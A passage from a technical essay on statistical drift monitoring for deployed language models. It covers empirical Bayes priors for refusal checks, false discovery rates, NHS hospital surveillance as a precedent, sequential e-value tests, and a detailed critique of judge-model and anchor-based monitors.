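With 100 past observations, this raises the threshold from 2.84 to about 3.5. The higher threshold only slightly increases the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, from about 6 observations to 7.

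Longer baselines also help, but they may need to be very long. *Controlling the EWMA $S^2$ control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) recommends at least 100 baseline samples for a chart that monitors variance. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) says that a chart generally needs "impractically large" samples to perform as well as one with a known baseline.

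### Fitting a prior to 200 refusal checks

Suppose each of the 200 checks tracks refusals on a different type of prompt. In the baseline period, the checks average 2.0 refusals in 20 runs, with a variance of 3.43 between checks. If every check had the same 10% refusal rate, the variance would be 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8. The extra variance comes from real differences between the prompt types.

A beta distribution is a convenient way to describe those differences. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). The larger their sum, the more alike the refusal rates are. If p is the mean rate and n the number of runs, then:

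variance of the counts = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)/(a + b + 1))

Setting this equal to 3.43 gives a + b = 20, and the mean of 10% then gives a = 2 and b = 18. The prior is therefore Beta(2, 18), which has the same weight as 20 extra runs with two refusals.

Suppose one check had no refusals in its 20 baseline runs. We update the prior by adding the refusals to a and the other outputs to b, which gives Beta(2, 38). The estimated refusal rate is 2/40, or 5%, halfway between the check's own 0% and the overall 10%. Moving a check's estimate toward the overall rate in this way is called shrinkage.

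The monitor also needs to know how many refusals to expect in the next 20 runs. The beta-binomial distribution gives the probability of k refusals in n new runs, averaged over all the rates that are still plausible:

P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, B is the beta function, and a and b are now 2 and 38. The probabilities of zero, one, two and three refusals are 43.3%, 30.4%, 15.5% and 6.7%, leaving 4.1% for four or more. Other methods judge the same result differently:

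| Method | Probability of at least 4 refusals in 20 if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| Treat the observed rate of 0% as exact | 0% |
| Treat the shrunken rate of 5% as exact | 1.6% |
| Beta-binomial | 4.1% |
| Fisher's exact test, one-sided (no prior) | 5.3% |

Treating the observed refusal rate as exact causes many false alarms, because even one refusal would seem impossible for a check with none in its baseline. About 46 of the 200 checks would have no baseline refusals, and about 26 of those would have at least one in the next 20 runs, even though nothing had changed.

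Treating the shrunken rate as exact causes a smaller error, but correcting for multiple checks magnifies it. With 200 checks, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.00025. If the refusal rate were known to be 5%, seven refusals would meet that limit. Under the beta-binomial, seven or more refusals have a probability of 0.0014, nearly six times the limit, so the correct threshold is nine.

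The prior also adds power. For a check with no baseline refusals, Fisher's test at the 5% level raises an alarm at five refusals, while the beta-binomial test raises one at four. If the refusal rate rose to 25%, the check would detect the rise 77% of the time with the prior and 59% without it.

These gains come with a weaker guarantee. The 4.1% is an average over unchanged checks that had no baseline refusals, and some of those checks will have had none only by chance. If a check's true refusal rate is 15%, four or more refusals occur 35% of the time. An auditor who has to defend each alarm may prefer Fisher's test, which controls the false-positive rate for each check separately.

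The average is also only as accurate as the prior. Harmless questions and requests for weapons instructions would have very different refusal rates, and one beta distribution would describe the mixture badly. The auditor should fit a separate prior to each group and choose the groups before seeing the new results. A prior fitted to 200 checks is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points for the mean rate, but one fitted to five checks would be very imprecise.

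For a betting test, the auditor can bet against the beta-binomial's predictions instead of a fixed 5% refusal rate. The predicted chance of a refusal is 2/40 for the first new output, and 3/41 for the second if the first was a refusal. The limit on false alarms then holds on average over the checks, however long monitoring continues. Evidence accumulates more slowly because the prediction gradually adapts to the model's current refusal rate.

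### Short baselines for continuous scores

For scores such as toxicity or answer length, the variance is often harder to estimate than the mean. With only five old and five new outputs, a few scores that happen to be similar can make the estimated variance far too small, so an ordinary difference triggers an alarm. With hundreds of checks, this is bound to happen in at least one.

Gordon Smyth's moderated t-test, published in 2004 for gene-expression data, shrinks each variance towards a typical value for all the checks:

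s̃² = (d₀s₀² + ds²) / (d₀ + d)

Here s² is the check's own variance estimate and d is its degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of estimated means. The values of s₀² and d₀ come from all the checks together. The less the true variances differ between checks, the larger d₀ is and the stronger the shrinkage.

Suppose the average toxicity score rises by 0.04 between two sets of five outputs. The check's own standard deviation is 0.02, which gives t = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.013 on 8 degrees of freedom. If the typical standard deviation across checks is 0.04 and d₀ is also 8, the shrunken standard deviation is 0.032. Then t falls to 2.0 and the p-value rises to about 0.06, even with 16 degrees of freedom. When a check's scores happen to look unusually noisy, shrinkage lowers its standard deviation and makes a real change easier to detect.

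### The chance that an alarm is false

To calculate the local false discovery rate, the probability that a particular alarm is false, Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, assumes that each check is unchanged with probability p₀ and changed with probability p₁ = 1 − p₀. If f₀ and f₁ are the distributions of a result z in the two groups, Bayes' rule gives:

fdr(z) = p₀f₀(z) / (p₀f₀(z) + p₁f₁(z))

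Suppose 10% of the refusal checks have changed, and a changed check is equally likely to have any refusal rate from 0 to 100%. Each count from 0 to 20 then has a probability of 1/21 after a change. For the check with no baseline refusals:

| Refusals in the next 20 runs | Probability of this count if unchanged | Chance that the check is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 83% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 65% |
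| 6 | 0.32% | 38% |
| 7 | 0.10% | 16% |

Four refusals are significant at the 5% level, but the model has probably not changed. Efron reports a case only if its local false discovery rate is at most 20%, which here requires seven refusals.

The same rule applies to e-values. When an e-value is the ratio f₁/f₀, *E-values* (2019) gives the local false discovery rate as p₀/(p₀ + p₁e). If 10% of checks have changed, a check with an e-value of 20 still has a 31% chance of being unchanged, and reducing that chance to 20% takes an e-value of 36. If only 1% have changed, an e-value of 20 leaves an 83% chance of no change. Ville's inequality still limits how often unchanged streams reach 20, but an auditor also has to consider how many streams have changed.

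With enough checks, the data can replace most of these assumptions. Efron's main example compares 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. Seventeen genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3, compared with about 2.7 expected by chance alone, so roughly one in six of the 17 was probably a false discovery. This calculation doesn't require knowing how large the real differences are, because it uses the total number of results in that range.

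### Estimating the null from the checks

That calculation assumes that z-scores from unchanged cases follow the standard normal distribution. With thousands of cases, the analyst can check this. Most cases are probably unchanged, so the middle of the z-score histogram should match the standard normal curve. If it is too wide or too narrow, Efron fits a normal curve to the middle and uses that as the null distribution, which he calls the empirical null.

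The choice between the standard and empirical null can decide the result. In a study of 3,226 genes in women with one of two types of breast-cancer mutation, the middle of the histogram was wider than expected under the standard null. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 107 genes with the standard null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV study of 7,680 genes, the middle was narrower than expected, and switching to the empirical null raised the number of discoveries from 22 to 180.

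Dependence between measurements is one cause of a wrong width, and Efron found strong correlations between samples in both studies. In the earlier example of 20 conversations with five outputs each, correlation within conversations tripled the variance, so z-scores from an unchanged model would have a standard deviation of 1.73. If all 200 checks used such data, about 52 would exceed the 1.96 threshold by chance. An auditor who fitted an empirical null would see the extra width and could raise the threshold to about 3.4 without knowing the cause.

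Correlation between the checks can also change the width, even when each z-score is individually correct. Efron shows that with the amount of correlation in the breast-cancer data, the standard deviation of the null scores could easily be 1.10 on a particular occasion, which would more than double the number of unchanged cases below −3.

An empirical null fitted to only 200 checks is imprecise. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 cases, the estimated width of the null had a standard error of about 0.03, which implies about 0.08 for 200 checks. An estimate that is 8% too small roughly triples the false-positive rate at a nominal 0.00025. A *Comment* (2008) on Efron's paper calls the reasons for his steps "unattractively ad hoc", although its own model-based analysis produced similar results.

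### When every check moves together

The empirical null depends on most checks being unchanged. Efron assumes at least 90% are, which is reasonable for genes but not for checks on a language model, because the provider may replace the model overnight, which could change every behaviour at once.

Suppose a new model raises all 200 z-scores by 2. With the standard null, about 103 checks would exceed 1.96 in either direction. A null fitted to that day's results would be centred at 2 instead of 0 and leave about 10 alarms, the same number as on an ordinary day. If the changes instead go in different directions, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 2, the standard deviation of the z-scores rises to 2.24, and the fitted null widens to match, which again hides the change.

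The auditor can avoid this by fitting the null to past days when the model was stable, then applying it unchanged to today's results. Using many days also makes the fit more precise, though by less than the same number of independent z-scores would, because a check's z-scores on different days share the same baseline error.

The second safeguard is a global test of all the checks together. For n checks with an average z-score of z̄ and an average correlation of ρ between pairs, the combined statistic is:

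Z = √n × z̄ / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example where every score rises by 2, Z is about 28 if the checks are independent, 8.5 if ρ is 0.05 and 2.8 if ρ is 0.5. Correlation greatly weakens the evidence, but here it is still fairly strong even when the checks are highly correlated.

Changes in opposite directions would cancel out in this average, so the monitor should also add up the squared z-scores. For 200 independent, unchanged checks, the sum is about 200, with a standard deviation of 20. In the example with changes in both directions, it would be about 1,000. If the checks are correlated, the monitor can again compare the result with past days. With 60 comparable past days, an unchanged day would have a higher sum than all of them about 1 time in 61. Both global tests have to share the overall error limit with the individual checks.

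### Hospital surveillance in England

England's health regulator used similar methods to monitor hospitals. In *Local and marginal control charts*, Grigg, Spiegelhalter and Jones (2009) analysed 4.5 years of reports of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, from 173 NHS hospital trusts. They used empirical Bayes shrinkage to estimate a baseline for each trust, then ran local charts, which compare a trust with its own past, and relative charts, which compare it with other trusts. They also controlled the false discovery rate across all the charts.

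Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe the surveillance system that the regulator launched in 2007 to look for unusually high death rates. They model the standardised score zᵢₜ of trust i at time t as:

zᵢₜ ~ N(θᵢ, σ²), where θᵢ ~ N(θ₀, τ²)

θᵢ is the hospital trust's own baseline, θ₀ is the national average, σ² is the variation within a trust over time, and τ² is the acceptable variation between trusts. As few as two past observations per trust can be enough to fit this model. Pulling the most extreme scores in to a chosen percentile before estimating the variances keeps failing trusts from inflating the estimates.

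Shrinkage corrects for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low result to be followed by a more typical one. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 MRSA cases in one year and 23 in the next. The government based the trust's targets on the second year alone. Because that year was unusually low, the trust missed its targets in the following three years with ordinary results of 40, 41 and 38 cases. It met its target in the fourth year, with 17.

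The local chart uses the score (zᵢₜ − θ̂ᵢ)/σ̂, where the hats mark estimates. This score doesn't account for the remaining uncertainty in the baseline. Suppose σ² = 1, τ² = 0.5 and the baseline comes from two observations. The shrunken estimate then has an error variance of 0.25, so the true standard deviation of the local score is √1.25, or 1.12. A threshold set for a 0.1% false-positive rate on a single reading would produce a rate of nearly 0.3%. Updating the baseline as more data arrive reduces this error.

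The surveillance system could track about 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 trusts, or roughly 200,000 CUSUMs at a time. To compare them, it converted each CUSUM into a p-value. Limiting false discoveries to 10% generally led to p-value thresholds near 0.001, so the regulator fixed the threshold at 0.001, partly because one that changed with the data would have been hard to explain to the public.

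The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. This is surprisingly few, because even if nothing had changed, 200,000 CUSUMs would have about 200 p-values below 0.001 at any one time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the system combined small patient groups, which reduced the number of charts, and a CUSUM that stays above its threshold for several quarters may count as only one new alert.

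Between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator reviewed 85 alerts and pursued 42 of them with the trusts. Some of the other 43 may have come from changes in how a hospital records its data rather than from chance. In 2009–10, about 30% of the mortality alerts led to an improvement plan. These figures show that the alerts were useful, but they don't measure the false discovery rate. In the published discussion, Sheila Bird asked for a record of what happened after each alert, and Ian Hunt objected that the paper did not address the power to detect real problems.

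The system did flag Mid Staffordshire, where an investigation later found sustained excess mortality and serious organisational failures. The trust had been triggering alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly attributed them to how it coded its data. By the time the regulator opened its investigation in March 2008, the bottleneck was responding to alerts rather than detecting problems.

A language-model auditor could use the same two kinds of chart to monitor many endpoints that serve one open model. The local chart would compare each endpoint with its own past, and the relative chart would compare it with the other endpoints. Grigg and colleagues remove the overall trend before looking for unusual trusts, which suits a regulator looking for individual failures. An auditor who did the same could miss an update that affected every endpoint.

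Published language-model drift monitors that use empirical Bayes baselines are hard to find and may not exist. The hospital system is therefore the closest large-scale precedent, but hospital deaths and model outputs may vary in very different ways.

### A prior on the size of the change

The priors for refusal rates and hospital baselines describe normal behaviour, so an error in them changes the false-positive rate. A prior can instead describe how large a change is likely to be. If the auditor fixes that prior in advance, a poor choice reduces only the test's power.

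The mixture sequential probability ratio test averages the likelihood ratios for many alternatives, weighted by a prior, whereas Wald's test uses a single alternative. If nothing has changed, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so their weighted average does too, whatever the weights. Herbert Robbins studied the test in 1970, and *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) applied it to A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product.

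For independent scores with a known baseline mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, and a normal prior on the change with mean 0 and variance τ², the average after n scores is:

Λₙ = √(1/(1 + nτ²)) × exp(n²τ²x̄² / (2(1 + nτ²)))

where x̄ is the mean score so far. Raising an alarm when Λₙ reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%. *A New Framework for Online Testing of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) also describes an always-valid p-value, the smallest error limit at which the test would already have raised an alarm. The next table shows how far x̄ must be from zero, in standard errors, to trigger an alarm:

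| Number of scores | Prior expects large changes (τ = 1) | Prior expects small changes (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

With τ = 0.1, the test is very slow to detect a large change but better at finding a small one in a long stream. Both versions have the same false-alarm limit.

That limit fails if the baseline is wrong. With τ = 0.1, the check raises an alarm after 1,000 scores if their mean is more than about 0.096 from the baseline. A baseline mean estimated from 100 outputs is typically off by 0.1, so the check would often raise an alarm by then even if the model had not changed.

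The auditor also can't choose the prior using the data under test. If the auditor picked the alternative that best fits the scores so far, the monitor would raise an alarm whenever x̄ was at least 2.45 standard errors from zero. With a check after every score, every unchanged stream would eventually trigger an alarm. Learning the prior from earlier changes, or from other models, preserves the guarantee.

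### A Bayes-factor monitor for API traffic

*Using sequential drift detection to test the API economy* (Ackerman, Dube and Farchi, 2021) applies a prior of this kind to calls between software components. Its example is an online shop in which components such as the shopping cart and the currency converter call one another. The monitor looks for changes in how often each pair of components appears. An auditor could use the same method for categories of model output, such as refusals, partial answers and full answers.

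The monitor starts with the baseline frequencies and updates its predictions after each call. It uses a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. Each new call multiplies the evidence by:

(current predicted probability of that pair) / (baseline probability of that pair)

The running product is a Bayes factor, which compares how well the updated and baseline frequencies predict the data. If the baseline is correct, the expected multiplier is exactly 1, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1. The monitor is therefore a betting test that raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1/α.

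The researchers simulated 500 streams of 1,000 calls for each level of drift, replacing a share of the calls with ones drawn from a second, fairly similar set of frequencies:

| Share of calls from the second set | Alarms at a 5% limit | Alarms at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no drift) | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| 10% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| 20% | 93.6% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 99.8% | 99.6% |

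The false-alarm rates are consistent with the limits, since 1.4% is seven streams and the limit allows five on average. But the simulation drew its no-drift streams from the baseline frequencies, so those frequencies were exactly right by design. In practice they would be estimates, and the baseline contained only 89 calls.

Rare pairs make this a serious problem. A pair that accounts for 1% of calls has a 41% chance of not appearing among 89 calls. If it doesn't appear, the monitor gives it a baseline probability of about one in a million. When the pair first appears later, the evidence barely changes because the updated prediction is still tiny, but if it appears again around the 200th call, the evidence increases more than 3,000-fold. Two or three ordinary calls could therefore trigger an alarm in an unchanged system, whatever limit the auditor had chosen.

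A larger minimum probability for unseen pairs would help. The auditor could set it with empirical Bayes, using baselines from many similar systems to estimate how often pairs missing from a short record turn up later. As with the refusal checks, the null would then have to include the uncertainty in the baseline, and the false-alarm limit would hold on average over systems like those used to fit the prior.

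The monitor also responds slowly to late changes, because after a long quiet period new calls shift its predictions only a little. The researchers suggest giving less weight to older calls but leave this for future work. The false-alarm limit would still hold if the reweighting affected only the predictions, since any set of probabilities based on past calls still gives an expected multiplier of 1. Discarding old losses from the running product would break the limit, because it would in effect give the monitor new money to bet with.

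## Quality scores from a judge model that can itself change

Many teams grade their product's answers with a judge model, a language model that scores another system's outputs. When the average score falls, the product may have got worse or the judge may have become stricter. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that even editing the judge's instructions can change an evaluation's conclusions. Human labels can separate the two causes, but they are expensive, so a practical monitor can use only a few.

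### Alarms for harmful changes only

A quality monitor doesn't need to react to every change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor risk, which is the average loss per output, such as the share of answers that are wrong. Their monitor raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that risk has risen by more than a tolerance ε:

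lower confidence bound on current risk > upper confidence bound on baseline risk + ε

The monitor calculates the upper bound once, and this bound allows for error in the estimated baseline. It recalculates the lower bound as new labels arrive, so the lower bound has to hold at all times simultaneously. If the upper bound fails with probability at most δ₁, and the lower bound ever fails with probability at most δ₂, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂.

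Suppose people find 100 errors in 1,000 baseline answers. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent losses between 0 and 1, gives an upper bound at 97.5% confidence of:

0.10 + √(ln 40 / 2000) ≈ 0.143

With a tolerance of 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current error rate passes 19.3%, although the team's limit is 15%. Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas with 1,000 baseline points, such bounds gave a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 in this example.

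One experiment tested a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits on distorted ones, allowing accuracy to drop by up to 10 points. Only shifting the digit's position consistently harmed accuracy, though to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. A test for any change in the images could have raised an alarm for the harmless distortions too.

The error rate can vary over time without breaking the guarantee, because "current risk" means the average since monitoring began. This makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 outputs and then jumps to 30%, the running average takes another 333 outputs to reach 15%. If the jump comes after 10,000 outputs instead, it takes another 3,333. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so any alarm would count as false.

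One solution, which Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe, is to start a new test at every output, as e-detectors do, but this guarantees only an average run length. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change-detection method to the same problem. Its expected delay is shorter when the loss rises more.

### Correcting cheap scores with a few human labels

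Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, keep this alarm rule but need fewer human labels. (They are a different group from the developers of IRIS.) A judge model labels many outputs, people label a few others, and the monitor uses the human labels to correct the judge's average error:

estimated risk = η × (judge's average loss on outputs without human labels) + average of (human loss − η × judge's loss) on outputs with human labels

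The weight η determines how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose η is 1 and the judge marks 14% of 1,000 answers as wrong. People check 100 other answers and find 10 errors, while the judge marks 12 of the same 100 as wrong. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 0.14 + (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.12.

This estimate is unbiased as long as people label a random sample of the same traffic, no matter how inaccurate the judge is or whether it changes between batches. A stricter judge raises both of its averages by the same expected amount, so the two increases cancel out.

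A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge's losses have a correlation of 0.7 with the human losses, and there are 15 judge-only labels for each human label, the best η reduces the variance by 46%. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take 85% more of them. However, the estimate can now range from −η to 1 + η, and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range, so a poor judge can delay detection. Zhang and colleagues choose η from past batches, since choosing it from the current one could bias the estimate.

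They tested the method on a small language model that answered multiple-choice questions, with one human label and 15 judge labels at each step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the running risk passed its limit at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 on average, compared with 530 using human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the average fell to 450. On images that became gradually noisier, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800, while a method without new human labels never raised one.

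On unchanged question streams, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. The default settings elsewhere in the paper allow a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. At a 5% limit, the delays would be longer.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* tests a separate Python library implementation on 250 simulated streams of 100 batches each. With the false-alarm rate limited to 20%, the monitor raised almost no false alarms. When a new confidence interval was calculated for every batch instead, the false-alarm rate exceeded 20% before the streams ended.

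A worked example in GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an assistant that invents facts in 28% of conversations, below the team's limit of 30%. Each week, a judge model scores 100 conversations and people review 20. When nothing changed, weekly confidence intervals gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the monitor gave none.

In a second simulation, the true rate began climbing after week 16 and eventually reached 63%. The running average of the true rate passed 30% in week 25, but the monitor raised an alarm only in week 38, when the weekly rate was already about 55%. GLIDE's *Monitors* suggests averaging only recent batches to reduce this delay.

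### Li's two monitors

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines what happens when a team replaces human labels with scores from a stronger judge model. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every output. In the main set-up, a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scores a random 30%. The monitor uses these scores to correct the cheap judge's scores, but nothing corrects the strong judge if it changes.

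The main monitor scores each output from 0 to 1 on several rubrics, such as helpfulness and correctness, and sorts the outputs into strata, such as topics. Each combination of rubric and stratum has its own e-process, which tests the null hypothesis that the combination's average strong-judge score is no more than 0.05 below the baseline. Five rubrics and six topics make 30 e-processes. With a 10% limit on false alarms, the Bonferroni threshold for each is 30/0.1 = 300.

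Combining the topics would hide a decline confined to one of them. If scores fall by 0.30 on a topic with a sixth of the traffic, the overall average falls by only 0.05, which is consistent with the null hypothesis. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, separate e-processes for each topic detected it in about 72% of streams, while e-processes that combined the topics never detected it.

To monitor the strong judge, Li sets aside 200 anchors, which are items with fixed human ratings. After every five outputs, the current strong judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. For each rubric, the monitor calculates a gap:

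g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means that the judge and the human rating agree. The baseline gap q is the average over all anchors under the original judge. A second family of e-processes then bets that the gap has changed. Each rescored anchor multiplies the wealth by:

- 1 + λ(q − g) for the bet that the judge has become stricter;
- 1 + λ(g − q) for the bet that it has become more lenient.

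The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier anchor scores. Suppose the original judge on average scored items 0.04 higher than people did, so q is 0.52. If the current judge gives 0.50 to an anchor that people rated 0.75, g is 0.375. With λ = 1, the bet that the judge has become stricter multiplies its wealth by 1.145. Testing five rubrics in two directions each takes ten e-processes, so the threshold at a 10% limit is 100.

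The anchors' text and human ratings never change, so a change in the product can't affect them. Li combines the two monitors' alarms into one verdict, using a guard window of W outputs:

- **None:** neither monitor raises an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchors raise an alarm, and the main monitor either raises none or raises one no more than W outputs earlier.
- **System:** the main monitor raises an alarm, and the anchors raise none before it or in the next W outputs.

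The second case also covers anchor alarms that come any length of time before the main alarm. After a false anchor alarm, the rule therefore gives a "judge" verdict for every later decline in the product until someone resets the monitor. If the judge has not changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict is at most 10%. If nothing has changed, the chance of any verdict other than "none" is at most 20%.

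When both the product and the judge have changed, the intended verdict is "judge", because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable. The team then has to set a new baseline before it can tell whether the product also got worse.

### How the judge's change gets blamed on the product

A stricter judge lowers the scores of new outputs as well as those of the anchors, so both monitors start moving towards an alarm. If the main monitor gets there more than W outputs earlier, the team gets the wrong verdict. This timeline uses typical delays from Li's simulation of a judge whose scores fell by 0.25. It had only 50 anchors, with one rescored every 20 outputs and a guard window of 50:

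| Output | What happens |
|---|---|
| 300 | The judge becomes stricter, but the product stays the same. |
| 420 | The main monitor raises an alarm. |
| 470 | The guard window closes, and the verdict is "system". |
| 720 | The anchors raise an alarm, 250 outputs too late. |

By output 720, the team may already have withdrawn a healthy version of its product. The product was wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs on one dataset and 58 of 60 on the other. Using 200 anchors and rescoring one every five outputs cut the anchors' typical delay on the first dataset from 420 outputs to 120. Their alarm then came at around output 420, and the verdict was correct in all 60 runs.

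The number of scores explains much of the difference. If the six topics are equally common, each of the main monitor's e-processes gets about five strong-judge scores per 100 outputs. Rescoring an anchor every 20 outputs gives the same number, but the main monitor has 30 e-processes, any one of which can raise the alarm. Rescoring every five outputs gives the anchors 20 scores per 100.

Improving the main monitor without adding anchor scores therefore makes wrong verdicts more common. In Li's tests with a stricter prompt, 200 anchors and a window of 50, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 3% with the weakest main monitor to 33% with the strongest. A wider guard window reduces these errors, but the team has to wait longer before it can trust a "system" verdict.

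Li states in the conclusion that the chance of blaming the product for a change in the judge is at most 10%, but the proofs show only that this chance equals the probability that the main alarm comes more than W outputs before the anchors' alarm. In the first set of runs behind the timeline, this chance was 80%.

### Results on two datasets

Li used 1,498 items with human ratings from each of two public datasets, HelpSteer2 (assistant answers) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Each simulated stream had 1,200 outputs, and any change occurred at output 300. Most experiments used 60 streams per condition.

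Two of the judge changes were real. In one, Li replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Li calls this a silent version update, but the paper's appendix describes the replacement as a smaller model. In the other, Li gave the original judge a stricter prompt, instructing it to choose the lower score when torn between two. This lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and all of them by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The declines in the product and the 0.25 fall in the judge's scores were artificial.

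Li compared three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores:

| Method and dataset | False alarms on unchanged streams | Replacement judge detected | Strict prompt detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test, HelpSteer2 | 75% | 73% | 73% |
| Rolling z-test, TL;DR | 67% | 83% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, HelpSteer2 | 8% | 8% | 65% |
| Page–Hinkley, TL;DR | 3% | 40% | 100% |
| Anchor e-processes, HelpSteer2 | 3% | 97% | 97% |
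| Anchor e-processes, TL;DR | 3% | 83% | 100% |

The rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the baseline at the 5% level after every new anchor score, without correcting for repeated tests. Li calls it the industry default but cites no evidence of how widely teams use it. On HelpSteer2, it raised a false alarm before the change in 16 of 60 streams and detected the change in the other 44 (73%). The test is sensitive enough, but its alarms are weak evidence of a change because most unchanged streams also trigger one.

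The e-processes' 3% false-alarm rate comes from two alarms in 60 streams on each dataset. With so few streams, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, which is also the limit the theory guarantees.

Li used 60 separate unchanged streams to set the Page–Hinkley threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate. With so few streams, the actual rate would typically differ from 10% by about four percentage points. The standard Page–Hinkley test has no fixed baseline, so if Li used that version, a CUSUM with the same baseline as the e-processes would be a fairer comparison.

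Li also reports that the full system identified the replacement judge in 60 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs, which seems to contradict the 97% in the table. Two early false alarms would explain the difference if the table excludes them and the count of 60 includes them. On TL;DR, the system identified the change in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and a rescore every 20 outputs, it identified the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

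None of these runs blamed the product, but this says little about the verdict rule. A more lenient judge raises most scores, and the main monitor responds only to falls. The strict prompt is a better test because it pushes both monitors towards an alarm. Li combined 60 runs in which only the judge changed with 60 in which the product also declined:

| Guard window | Wrong "system" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong "system" verdicts, TL;DR |
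|---|---|---|
| 50 outputs | 29 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| 150 outputs | 18 of 120 | 1 of 120 |
| 300 outputs | 10 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

With the widest window, the verdict was therefore "judge" in 110 of 120 HelpSteer2 runs and all 120 TL;DR runs. (Li gives the TL;DR result as 240 of 240, but the published table has only 120 runs.) In half of these runs, the product had also declined, but a verdict of "judge" alone still counts as correct. When only the product declined, the system identified this in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs.

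At Li's prices, scoring 1,000 outputs with the strong judge costs $1.56. The main set-up costs about 64% of that, mostly for the 30% sample and the anchor scores. In the strict-prompt runs with the widest window, the cost rose to 68–71% on HelpSteer2. A version that cost 21% missed most declines in the product. None of these figures includes the cost of human ratings, which both datasets already had.

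### When the judge disagrees with itself

Li describes the anchors' baseline as exact because it averages the original judge's stored scores over the whole set, but this is true only if the judge would always give the same item the same score. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that one judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of cases in a conversation benchmark. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% self-consistency for a judge at a temperature of 1.0.

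Averaging removes much but not all of this noise. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used one judge to score 200 items per task ten times each. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. The smallest rises in score that Li's monitor had to detect were only slightly larger than the widest of these intervals.

Suppose each item's score has a 25% chance of landing one step lower on a five-point scale with steps of 0.25. If the judge scores 200 anchors once each, the baseline is typically off by about 0.008.

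If the differences between judge and human scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, this error would cause the best bet to raise a false alarm after about 10,000 anchor scores, or 50,000 outputs. If the baseline has twice the typical error, the false alarm would come after about 12,000 outputs. A busy product could reach that number in a day or two.

Li's experiments could not reveal this problem because the streams stop at 1,200 outputs and the simulated judge returns its stored score whenever it "rescores" an anchor. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, describes a similar problem with ordinary confidence intervals, which ignore variation from the prompt, the temperature and the choice of judge. These intervals become less reliable with more data because they narrow while the missing error stays the same size.

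Scoring every anchor ten times at the start would make the typical false alarm take about ten times as long to arrive. A more complete solution is to use Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, with a confidence bound on the baseline and a tolerance for small changes in the judge.

The main monitor has a slack of 0.05 to absorb errors in the baselines, but Li chose this value by judgement. Suppose each topic's baseline is the average score of 100 outputs, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. Each baseline then has a standard error of 0.025, and about 2.3% of baselines are more than 0.05 too high. With 30 independent baselines, there is about a 50% chance that at least one is this much too high, which would eventually trigger an alarm even if the product hadn't changed. Scores on different rubrics are usually correlated, which lowers this chance, but a team should still calculate the slack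 from its own data. Increasing the slack also makes the monitor miss larger declines.

### When the anchors stop matching the traffic

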